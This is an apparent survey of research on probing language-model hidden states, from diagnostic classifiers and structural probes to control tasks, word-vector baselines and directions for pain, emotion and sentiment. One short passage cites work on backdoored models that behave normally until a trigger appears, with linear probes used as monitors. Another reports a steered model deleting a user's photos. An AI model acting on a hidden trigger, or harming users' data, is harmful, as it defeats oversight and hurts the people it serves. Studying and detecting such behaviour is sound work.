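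*Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) studied vectors that represent whole sentences. Its probes had to predict a sentence's length, whether it contained a given word, and the order of two of its words. In the second task, every word that was a wrong answer for one sentence was a right answer for another, so a probe could not succeed by learning which words were usually right. In 2018, Alexis Conneau and colleagues added tasks, including predicting the depth of a sentence's parse tree, and compared trained networks with untrained ones. On several tasks, including identifying which words a sentence contained, the untrained networks did better than many trained ones.

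### Two ways to do arithmetic

Probes can also help decide between two explanations of how a network reaches its answers. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, trained networks to work out expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), one symbol at a time. They analysed a gated recurrent unit with 15 hidden units, a network with gates like an LSTM's but no separate cell state. It learned from expressions with one, two, four, five or seven numbers and also did well on other lengths, although its errors grew as expressions got longer.

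There are at least two ways to solve such an expression from left to right. The recursive strategy works out each pair of brackets separately and then combines the results. The cumulative strategy keeps a running total for the whole expression and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives:

| Input so far | Recursive: value in the current brackets | Cumulative: running total |
|---|---|---|
| (5 | 5 | 5 |
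| (5 − ((2 | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| (5 − ((2 − 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7 | −1 + 7 = 6 | 6 − 7 = −1 |
| (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) | 5 − 6 = −1 | −1 |

The running total goes up by 3 in the third row because two minus signs apply to the 3. Both strategies end at −1, so the network's answers cannot show which one it uses. But inside the inner brackets, the recursive strategy requires the network to store the 5 for later, while the cumulative strategy only requires it to store whether to add or subtract.

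Hupkes and colleagues trained linear probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict each strategy's values from the 15 hidden values after every symbol. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the probes' predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running totals but only 0.52 with the recursive values. Another probe predicted whether the next number should be added or subtracted. It was right 98 to 100% of the time for expressions with up to five numbers and 93% for those with nine.

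Looking at single units had been less conclusive. Two units changed sharply whenever the network had to switch between adding and subtracting, but one of them had almost no weight in the final answer.

The match with the cumulative strategy was poor for expressions that open a new bracket after each number, such as (1 − (2 − (3 − 4))). These should be the easiest for that strategy, because no number follows a closing bracket, so the network never has to recall an earlier sign. The match was excellent for expressions such as (((1 + 2) − 3) + 4), but there the two strategies produce the same values at every step, so the match doesn't favour either one. The probe's predictions also changed gradually, whereas a true running total changes only when a number arrives. Hupkes and colleagues therefore concluded that the network only roughly follows the cumulative strategy. They did not alter the running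 total partway through an expression to see whether the answer changed with it.

### Parse trees as distances

A dependency parse tree links each word to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* explains that in "the chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link from "was". "Store" is four links away, even though it is right next to "was" in the sentence.

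Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether ELMo's vectors contain such distances. They looked for a matrix B that makes

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

as close as possible to the tree distance between words i and j. The same B has to work for every sentence. It can ignore the parts of the vectors that have nothing to do with grammar.

Take the sentence "boys near Paris sleep", whose links are boys–near, near–Paris and boys–sleep. In this made-up example, B simply drops the last of four numbers:

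| Word | h | B h |
|---|---|---|
| boys | (0, 0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 0) |
| near | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Paris | (1, 1, 0, 4) | (1, 1, 0) |
| sleep | (0, 0, 1, 4) | (0, 0, 1) |

The squared distances are then as follows:

| Pair | In the tree | Between the full vectors | After B |
|---|---|---|---|
| boys–near | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| boys–sleep | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| near–Paris | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| boys–Paris | 2 | 6 | 2 |
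| near–sleep | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| Paris–sleep | 3 | 3 | 3 |

To turn distances into a tree, a program links the closest pair of words, then the next closest pair that is not yet connected, until it has connected all the words. With the full vectors, it would wrongly link "Paris" to "sleep". After applying B, it finds all three correct links.

The example also shows why squared distances suit trees. Each link has its own direction, at right angles to the others, so the squared distances add up along the path. Ordinary distances could not represent "the old dog barked", in which the other three words are each one link from "dog" and two from one another. Two points that are each 1 from a centre and 2 from each other must lie on opposite sides of it, which is impossible for every pair among three points.

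Hewitt and Manning measured the share of links that the probe recovered. A second probe of the same type predicted how deep each word lies in the tree, and they checked how often it found the root, the word at the top:

| Vectors | Correct links | Root found |
|---|---|---|
| None: link each word to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| Untrained LSTM applied to those word vectors | 59.8% | 64.4% |
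| First layer of ELMo | 77.0% | 86.5% |

The untrained LSTM is the most informative baseline, because it has the same capacity as a layer of ELMo but has learned nothing. It mostly produced chains of neighbouring words with small deviations. ELMo's 17-point lead over it is good evidence that training arranges the vectors by grammar. This arrangement takes up a small part of the space, since giving B more than 64 or 128 dimensions did not improve the results further.

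ELMo's vector for a word reflects the text on both sides of it, so the finding applies to whole sentences and does not show that a model has the tree available while it is still predicting the next word. The score also does not measure everything ELMo contains about grammar. Hewitt and Manning expect a more powerful probe to recover more links, but they wanted to test one specific claim about distances.

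### How well untrained networks do

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, showed that a probe's accuracy can be misleading unless it is compared with an untrained baseline. They trained two LSTM language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, on 63 million sentences. Their probes had a hidden layer of 1,000 units and predicted either the part of speech or a supertag, one of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. A simpler baseline always chose the most frequent tag for each word.

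| Task and share of labelled sentences used | Most frequent tag | Untrained LSTM | Trained language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, all | 89.9% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| Supertags, all | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| Supertags, 1% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 83.9% |

With a classifier trained on all the labels, the untrained network achieved more than half of the trained models' improvement over the baseline of predicting the most frequent tag. With 1% of the labels, the untrained network fell below that baseline, while the trained models lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags.

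Zhang and Bowman's explanation is that an untrained LSTM mixes each word with its neighbours in an arbitrary but consistent way. Given enough examples, a probe can recognise the neighbours from the mixture and memorise which tags go with which combinations. To test this, they trained probes to name a nearby word from the hidden state. The probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. The trained models' advantage on tags must therefore come from an arrangement that makes the tags easier to learn, rather than from preserving the words more faithfully. Plate's warning to Elman had left this open.

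An untrained baseline also helps in comparisons between layers. In earlier work on translation networks, classifiers predicted parts of speech better from the first layer than from the second. Zhang and Bowman found the same pattern in networks with random weights, so the network's design can produce it without any training.

### When the probe learns the task itself

In principle, a good enough probe could predict parts of speech from any vectors that preserve the words of the sentence. Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by memorising words. For each word in the vocabulary they drew a tag at random, with common tags more likely, and applied that tag wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always be a preposition. They trained the same kind of probe on these random tags, which they called a control task, and defined

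selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, the results for parts of speech were these:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

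The large probe gained a tenth of a point on the real tags but learned the random ones almost as well. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, the usual way to constrain such probes, did not help.

Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. With a linear probe, the figures for parts of speech were these:

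| Vectors | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe on the second layer is hardly more accurate than one on an untrained network. But individual words are harder to identify from the second layer's vectors, so a probe that still gets 96.6% of the tags right probably relies on something more general. Hewitt and Liang offer this as an alternative to the view that the first layer represents parts of speech better. The second layer's advantage does not extend to all grammar. When a simple probe had to find the word that each word depends on, the first layer had higher selectivity than the second (6.7 versus 6.2) and was five points more accurate.

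Other researchers agreed that probes need baselines but criticised control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" a single tag, although the word can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy is then pure memorisation, which makes the task unlike language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that probes a model through prompts scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it the least selective method in the comparison, although another test had indicated the opposite. Vectors that make words easy to identify also help with a random task, which Hewitt and Liang had assumed only the probe could learn. Low selectivity can therefore reflect the model's vectors as well as the probe.

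Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of how much information someone would need to reconstruct the labels from the vectors. In one version this is

bits to describe the probe − Σ log₂ P(correct label | h)

If a probe gives every correct label a probability of one half, encoding the labels takes one bit each, plus the bits needed to describe the probe. A large probe that memorises thousands of words has a long description, so it scores badly even if its predictions are accurate. Unlike selectivity, this measure does not require finding the right probe size first.

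### Information that the model does not use

A probe that passes all these tests still shows only that the information is easy to extract. A simple case shows why a model might not use it. Suppose that the model's score for a word is u · h, where u is the word's list of output weights, and that a probe reads a property from w · h. Removing the direction w from h, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with gender in word vectors, changes the score to

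u · h − (w · h)(w · u) / ‖w‖²

If u and w are at right angles, w · u is zero and the score stays the same, however accurate the probe was. In earlier layers, the path to the output is more complicated, so a researcher has to run the rest of the model to see the effect.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned this into a general test in *Amnesic Probing*. They removed a property from the vectors of BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words, and measured how much its word predictions worsened. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered for BERT's predictions, so ranking properties by probe accuracy does not show which ones a model relies on.

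Barez and colleagues point out that removal has the same weaknesses as ablation. A second copy of the information can hide the effect, and the procedure may damage other information. Removing the same number of random directions gives a rough idea of how much damage to expect from the procedure itself.

Barez and colleagues also describe activation patching, which tests whether the information is enough to change the output, while removal tests whether the model needs it. The researcher takes only the part of a hidden state that the probe reads and copies it from one sentence's state into another's. For example, if the researcher copies the part that encodes number from the state for "the boys" into the state for "the boy", a model that uses that part should now favour "greet" over "greets".

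### The standard in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, researchers routinely used control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) used them when probing for parts of speech, because a probe can reach high accuracy just by learning each word's most common label, such as "verb" for "walk".

Later work has adapted the controls to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which hidden states from a transformer's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The average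 difference was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

Barez and colleagues (2026) set out what they expect of a probing study:

- Report results on control tasks.
- Use the simplest probe that will do, unless there is a reason for a more complex one.
- Test whether the model uses the information, by removal or patching.
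- Show how results change from layer to layer, not just the best score.
- Distinguish the presence of information from its use.
- Repeat the study with other random starting values and other divisions of the data.

They also warn that a low score does not prove a property is absent, since the probe may be too weak to find it. They recommend using probes mainly to suggest hypotheses to test with interventions.

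For some purposes, however, detection is enough. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2024 on models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the text. A linear probe told triggered cases from normal ones almost perfectly, although none of the examples used to build it contained the trigger. Such a monitor only has to raise an alarm, so it can be useful even if the model never uses the direction the probe reads.

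## How much of what is decoded from large language models is already in word vectors?

Control tasks and untrained networks help show whether a probe has learned its task by itself, but not what kind of information a trained model supplies. Researchers can investigate this by giving the same probe averaged word vectors instead of the model's hidden states. A word vector records only which words tend to occur near which others, so anything a probe can read from it requires no processing of the text in context. Chater and Conkey had made a similar check when they rebuilt Elman's tree from counts.

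### Maps from newspapers

Geography was an early test case. *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (Louwerse and Zwaan, 2009) applied latent semantic analysis to samples of three American newspapers and computed the cosine between the vectors of every pair of 50 large US cities. It then placed the cities on a plane using multidimensional scaling, which puts similar items close together. The correlation between this map and the real one was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. The method recovers only relative positions. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) points out that the method cannot distinguish a map from one with north and south reversed.

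A regression trained on places with known coordinates does not have this problem. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) used word2vec vectors for 260 countries and 1,645 cities to predict facts from a public database, including their coordinates. For cities left out of training, the distances between predicted positions had a correlation of 0.88 with the real distances. The correlation between the vectors' cosines and the real distances was only 0.45 in absolute value. For countries, the correlations were 0.49 for predicted positions and 0.36 for cosines.

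To score numerical facts, Gupta and colleagues measured how far each prediction moved a country from its true rank, as a share of the whole list:

| Fact about a country | Error with word2vec | Error when always predicting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | 7% | 30% |
| GDP per person | 11% | 27% |
| Telephone code | 12% | 27% |
| Total GDP | 22% | 34% |
| ISO country number | 26% | 23% |

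Telephone codes are predictable because they follow geography; those that begin with 2, for example, are mostly in Africa. ISO numbers are roughly alphabetical, so the text around a country's name carries no information about them. The regression also placed Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean, where Mauritius and the Seychelles are, plausibly because people write about all these islands in similar terms.

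### Places and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, asked whether large language models learn superficial statistics or more coherent representations of the real world, and reported evidence for the latter. They ran 39,585 place names and the names of 37,539 historical figures through Llama-2, a family of transformer language models. Linear probes then predicted each place's coordinates and each person's year of death from the hidden state at the end of the name. They measured accuracy by

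R² = 1 − Σ(true − predicted)² / Σ(true − average)²

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. On names left out of training, R² rose from 0.88 for the smallest model to 0.91 for the largest on coordinates, and from 0.79 to 0.84 on year of death.

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised the objection that a probe can contain a map that the model lacks. If a model records only which country a place is in, the probe can learn to multiply each country's feature by that country's latitude. For example, Oslo is at about 60° north and Tromsø at 70°, while in Kenya Mombasa is at −4° and Lodwar at 3°. A program given only the country could predict the average of each pair, 65° and −0.5°. Its R² would be 0.98, although its predictions would not show which Norwegian city is further north.

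Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so guessing would score 0.5. Leaving the country out raised the error for the largest model from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes put missing countries in roughly the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has learned coordinates of its own, since features for larger regions could give the same result. When they left out a century of historical figures instead, the error hardly changed (0.115 versus 0.119).

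They also tested whether the model uses such information. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, they set a single unit that tracks dates to different values, and this changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film and book.

Gurnee and Tegmark wrote that earlier work with word vectors and text statistics covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. But they cited a study by Gupta and colleagues whose data and correlation for cities do not fit this description. Gurnee and Tegmark did not test word vectors on their own data.

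### The same names in word vectors

Barenholtz made that comparison in 2026, with the same names, the same division into training and test items and the same type of probe. The vector for a name was the average of the vectors of its words:

| Vectors | R², coordinates | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| word2vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText, a later kind of word vector | 0.59 | 0.57 |
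| Llama-2, published results | 0.88–0.91 | 0.79–0.84 |

An average of word vectors cannot distinguish between places or people that share a name. To avoid this problem, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own vector, so Paris in France and Paris in Texas have different vectors. Each vector is fitted to the words around links to its article and to the articles connected with it. This table covers only the names that have such a vector. Pythia-2.8B is a smaller transformer.

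| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, words averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

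The article vectors match Pythia's R² on coordinates and come close to Llama-2's on year of death, but their median error on places is twice Pythia's and three times Llama-2's. They are therefore as good as a transformer only by R². R² squares the errors, so a few very large ones count heavily. For example, errors of 1, 1, 1 and 9 degrees have about the same sum of squares as four errors of 4.6 degrees, but their median is 1 instead of 4.6. Pythia must therefore be fairly accurate about most places and badly wrong about some.

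The article vectors also have two advantages over the transformers. Barenholtz supplies the identity of each place or person, which a transformer must infer from the name. The vectors come from Wikipedia, which is also the main source of the place names. Barenholtz therefore presents them as proof that fixed associations can support this much decoding, rather than as a fair comparison with the transformers.

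Transformers also have fixed vectors at the input, one for each word or part of a word. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that the input vectors of RoBERTa, another transformer, store semantic information. When Barenholtz averaged Llama-2-7B's input vectors for the parts of each name, the averages predicted latitude with an R² of 0.53, longitude with 0.60 and year of death with 0.52, about the same as ordinary word vectors. The rest of Llama-2's accuracy must come from the later layers, which process the parts of the name together.

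### Within countries and across continents

To find out what this extra accuracy consists of, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the true and predicted coordinates and correlated what was left. Predictions based only on the country would score zero. Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, Pythia 0.20 and 0.12, and GloVe 0.06 and 0.05. Yet the country alone is enough for an R² of 0.96 on these places. Barenholtz concludes that the transformers' advantage lies mostly in assigning places to the right country, a task well suited to word associations because places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions.

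A further analysis by Barenholtz gives a more favourable picture of Llama-2. It removes from the hidden states everything that a linear map can predict from the country, and trains a new probe on the rest:

| Llama-2-7B's hidden states | Correlation within countries, latitude / longitude |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.35 / 0.23 |
| Country removed | 0.55 / 0.53 |
| Country and anything word vectors predict removed | 0.46 / 0.39 |
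| Country and an equally large random part removed | 0.54 / 0.52 |

The hidden states contain considerably more information about position within a country than the first probe showed, probably because mistakes about the country had blurred its predictions. Word vectors account for only part of this information, which is the best evidence in the preprint that Llama-2 has information they lack. This could still be a finer kind of association, because places in Texas and Maine also appear near different words.

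The corresponding test for historical figures is less informative. No model ordered people within the same century well, with a correlation of at most 0.12. But the dates span nearly 2,800 years, and Llama-2's median error is close to a century, so it could hardly have ordered them well. A rough timeline would also put people in the right century, so success at that is not evidence against a model having one.

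Barenholtz also left whole continents out of the training data. Predictions from every set of vectors were then less accurate than always guessing the average of the held-out places. For Llama-2-7B, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. When the Americas were left out, its median longitude error for American places was 152 degrees, almost halfway round the globe.

This rules out a simple linear scale of longitude that works everywhere, but not every kind of map. A model could store positions in a curved coordinate system, and a probe trained on four continents then could not learn how the fifth fits in. For people, Barenholtz left out blocks of about two centuries or more, and the transformers kept a small advantage. R² was 0.11 for Pythia, 0.19 for Llama-2 and below zero for the word vectors. Associations should also produce some continuity over time, because neighbouring periods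 share vocabulary. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues had derived a smooth curve of years from co-occurrence alone.

### Pain and emotion

Some recent studies decode inner states instead of facts about the world. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction that represents pain in 25 transformer language models. They wrote 100 sentences about painful situations, such as injury, grief and humiliation, and 100 control sentences about fear, anger, misfortune, harmless sensations and neutral events. They calculated the direction as the difference between the average hidden states for the two groups, after removing the main patterns of variation among the controls.

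They measured AUC, the probability that a random pain sentence has a higher value on the direction than a random control sentence. Guessing gives 0.5. On sentences not used to build the direction, the models scored between 0.91 and 1.00. Barenholtz obtained 0.85 to 0.88 with averaged word vectors, whereas the best classifier based on surface features such as keywords reached 0.73. The word vectors scored much lower, 0.66 to 0.71, when pain sentences were compared with sentences about intense positive experiences.

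Tagliabue and colleagues added a test of this kind to a later version of their paper. Their four sets of word vectors separated pain from the controls about as well as Barenholtz's, but failed two other tests. The first was whether freely worded sentences and sentences from a rigid template give the same direction. The cosine between the two directions was 0.61 in the language models and at most 0.30 in the word vectors. The second test used conversations in which the user either mistreats the model or describes their own suffering. In the language models, mistreatment of the model scored 1.03 standard deviations higher than the user's suffering, while in the word vectors the difference ranged from −0.44 to 0.30.

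To rule out an effect of wording, Tagliabue and colleagues had the user direct the same insults at themselves, so that "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot". The value on the pain direction fell in at least 22 of the 25 models for each type of insult. Such a small change in wording would hardly affect an average of word vectors. The result shows that the direction depends on who is being insulted, which a list of painful words would not capture. The researchers acknowledge that the test alone does not distinguish the model's own pain from that of whoever speaks next, because they recorded the hidden state just before the model's reply.

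The evidence on emotions is less direct. Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2026 that directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 represent 171 emotion concepts. They derived these directions from stories the model wrote after being told never to name the emotion. Since Anthropic has not released the stories, Barenholtz used 709 stories on 12 emotions that another model wrote under the same instructions. Averaged word vectors identified the right emotion in 41 to 51% of stories on new topics, compared with 8% by guessing. Using only the vectors for the 12 emotion words, without training on any stories, still identified the right emotion in 28 to 33%.

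Banning the word "grief" therefore does not remove the vocabulary that goes with grief. But Barenholtz did not test a large language model on these stories, so the scores do not show how much better one would do. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) objects that the original method cannot separate an emotion from the situations that usually accompany it. This would be a problem even if the model went far beyond word associations.

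### What word vectors cannot test

Averaging discards word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector. Each word also keeps the same vector in every context. The scores of averaged word vectors are therefore a minimum for what associations can achieve, and a model that learned associations between words in context should do better. Llama-2 also learned from far more text, 2 trillion words and word parts compared with at most 6 billion for GloVe. Its higher scores could reflect the same kind of knowledge in greater detail, or they could come from a different kind of representation, which Barenholtz does not claim to have ruled out. The largest transformer in the comparison was Llama-2-7B, so the results don't show how much higher larger models would score.

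For the same reason, the tests by Tagliabue and colleagues show only that fixed word vectors, averaged over a sentence, cannot explain the pain direction. They do not establish the paper's broader conclusion that word statistics in general cannot explain it.

Interventions can't be compared between language models and word vectors, because a word vector has no output to change. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), moving Claude's hidden states along the emotion directions changed its preferences and how often it misbehaved. Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction to the hidden states of a 32-billion-parameter model and offered it a choice between deleting the user's photos and pressing a button that did nothing. It deleted the photos in 75% of trials, compared with 13% when they added random directions and 0% when they added nothing. But on about half the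 prompts in a further test, it named the harmful button both when asked which was better and when asked which was worse.

Such results show that the direction affects what the model does, but not that it represents pain, since a direction made up of associations with harm and worthlessness could also make a model more likely to give harmful answers.

More informative tests would separate a property from the words that usually accompany it. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) compares language models with word2vec and GloVe, and shuffles words among contexts to see what depends on the surrounding text. Barenholtz recommends reporting every decoding result alongside word vectors on the same items, and adding items whose described place or date conflicts with what their names suggest. For example, a text could put a town with a German name in southern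 Chile. A probe that placed the town in Chile would be picking up something the model had worked out from the text, rather than the name's association with Germany.

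## Do the early findings reappear in transformers?

Transformers learn to predict the next word, as LSTM language models did, but they have no gates and pass no state from word to word. A finding about LSTMs that recurs in transformers is more likely to come from the task or the text than from the LSTM's design. Researchers have looked inside transformers for the properties that LSTM units track, such as position in a line, sentiment and grammatical number.

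### Position in a line

In Karpathy's LSTM, one unit started each line with a high value that fell with every character. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They rewrapped a collection of prose at fixed widths between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line, the model gave high probability to breaks in the right places at every width.

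This task is harder than the LSTM's. The LSTM received one character at a time, so it could count by changing a value slightly at each step. Its lines were also all about 70 characters long. Claude receives tokens, which are words or parts of words, and their lengths aren't marked. It also has to infer the line width from earlier lines. In the study's main example, the width is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the likely continuation, " aluminum.", needs ten, so the model has to break the line.

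It does so in five steps:

1. The input vector for each token already encodes the token's length.
2. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the characters in the line so far. (A head is one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer.) Each head multiplies a rough number of tokens by the average length of about four characters and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across both layers reach 0.97.
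3. At each line break, the model records the length of the line that has just ended.
4. Other heads compare the current count with this width, which gives the number of characters left.
5. The model compares the characters left with the length of the word it is about to predict, and favours a line break if the word does not fit.

The fourth step explains why the model does not store the count as a single number. Attention compares vectors by their dot product. If the count i and the width k were single numbers, their product would keep growing with i and would not peak near the end of the line. Suppose instead that each is a point on a circle, at an angle of θ per character. A matrix can rotate the count forward by ε characters, and the dot product with the width is then

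cos θ(k − i − ε)

which is highest when ε characters remain.

With a made-up angle of 2° per character, this peak is too broad to be useful, because the value ten characters away is still 0.94. Averaging it with a faster wave of 12° per character lowers that value to 0.22, so more dimensions make the comparison sharper. But the average rises again to 0.75 at 30 characters from the peak. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar but fainter rebound in Claude. The model's counts lie on a twisting open curve, and six dimensions contain 95% of the variance. The model combines several heads, each with a different ε, because one head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters left.

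A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, although the model does not store the count along a straight line. The researchers had started with linear probes but made little progress because they did not yet know which quantities to look for. They identified the right ones with the help of features from a sparse dictionary, which are similar to those of a sparse autoencoder.

They also tested the mechanism by intervening on it, which Karpathy and colleagues had not done for their unit. Ablating the six dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average state for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

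A third test used the string "@@", which marks the start of a passage in records of code changes. Some of the counting heads respond to it as they do to a line break. When the researchers inserted it into ordinary prose without changing the line's length, it disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and the disruptive ones mostly came from code. The study leaves open how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, and how it handles words of several tokens.

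### Sentiment

Radford's sentiment unit came from an LSTM trained only on product reviews. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for a counterpart in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of transformers trained on general text. They recorded the vectors for 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives in sentences about films and used five methods to compute a sentiment direction. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the cosine similarity between any two of the five directions was 0.73 to 0.99.

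The direction involved many units. Radford suggested that the LSTM used a single unit because of its separate gates, but that reason does not apply to a transformer. A transformer's layers apply matrices to a word's vector and add their results to it, so a direction across many units works as well as a single unit.

Tigges and colleagues tested the direction on pairs of short texts from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, one of the collections Radford had used. They ran Pythia-1.4B on both texts in a pair and copied only the value along the direction from one run to the other:

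| How they found the direction | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Search for the direction with the largest effect on simple template sentences | 53.5% |
| Difference between the averages | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 16.8% |
| Random | 0.6% |

The probe's direction separated positive from negative words well but had less than a third of the effect of the best direction. The model had already classified all the texts correctly, so the figures may not apply to harder cases.

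The transformers also differ from Radford's model in where they store sentiment. The value of Radford's unit changed from character to character. The transformers store the sentiment of preceding words at commas, full stops and certain nouns, and attention heads later read it from there. Ablating the sentiment direction everywhere removed 76% of the model's accuracy above chance on the Treebank, and ablating it only at commas removed 36%.

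A later test suggests that the sentiment direction is real but leaves out a great deal. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write positive and negative versions of 221 events in four tones and for four kinds of reader, for a total of 3,536 texts. They ran the texts through Llama, Mistral and Gemma models and subtracted each negative version's vector from the matching positive version's vector. The average difference for new events was nearly parallel to the sentiment direction, with median cosines of 0.95 to 0.98.

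For a single pair of texts, however, the direction accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of the difference. Much of the rest probably reflects how the particular event was worded, but some reflects tone. When Du and colleagues added the tone components to Llama's states, judges found the result a better match for the intended tone in 92.8% of blind comparisons, and 98.7% of the texts kept the requested sentiment. The sentiment direction therefore captures what positive texts have in common, but not most of what distinguishes a particular positive text from its negative version.

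### Number agreement

In Lakretz's LSTM, one unit had to store the information that "boys" was plural through the words "near the car" until the verb. A transformer doesn't have to carry that information from word to word, because attention at "car" can get it directly from the vector for "boys".

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues, 2021) studied subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 and other transformers. It set units to the values they would have had if the subject had been plural instead of singular, or the reverse, and measured how much the model's preference between verb forms changed. The models relied on similar sets of units in sentences with similar structures, and used two distinct mechanisms depending on the structure. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) traced agreement in Pythia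 and Gemma models through the features of sparse autoencoders instead of units.

As in the LSTM, changing a transformer's internal values changes the verb it predicts, so the model uses the subject's number rather than just encoding it. The parallel with Lakretz's two units is weaker, because the transformer findings involve sets of units and sparse features. A single feature can involve many units, so these findings don't show that a transformer depends on only one or two.

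### What it means for a concept to be a direction

Researchers cite findings such as the sentiment direction in support of the linear representation hypothesis, the view that networks represent concepts as directions. Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch defined it precisely in 2023. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), their definition uses counterfactuals, such as two words that differ in one concept, and applies to both a model's input and output.

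Let λ be the transformer's final vector for a context and γ(y) its output vector for a word y. The softmax then gives

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

On the output side, gender is a direction if γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and all similar differences are positive multiples of the same vector. On the input side, it is a direction d if adding d to λ makes the female word in each pair more probable relative to the male one, without affecting unrelated choices such as "king" or "kings". Adding d changes the two log-ratios by

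d · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) and d · (γ(kings) − γ(king))

The direction d must have a positive dot product with the output difference for gender and a zero dot product with the one for number. It is therefore at right angles to the number difference, but it need not be parallel to the gender difference. So the best direction for changing a model's output can differ from the direction that separates its output vectors.

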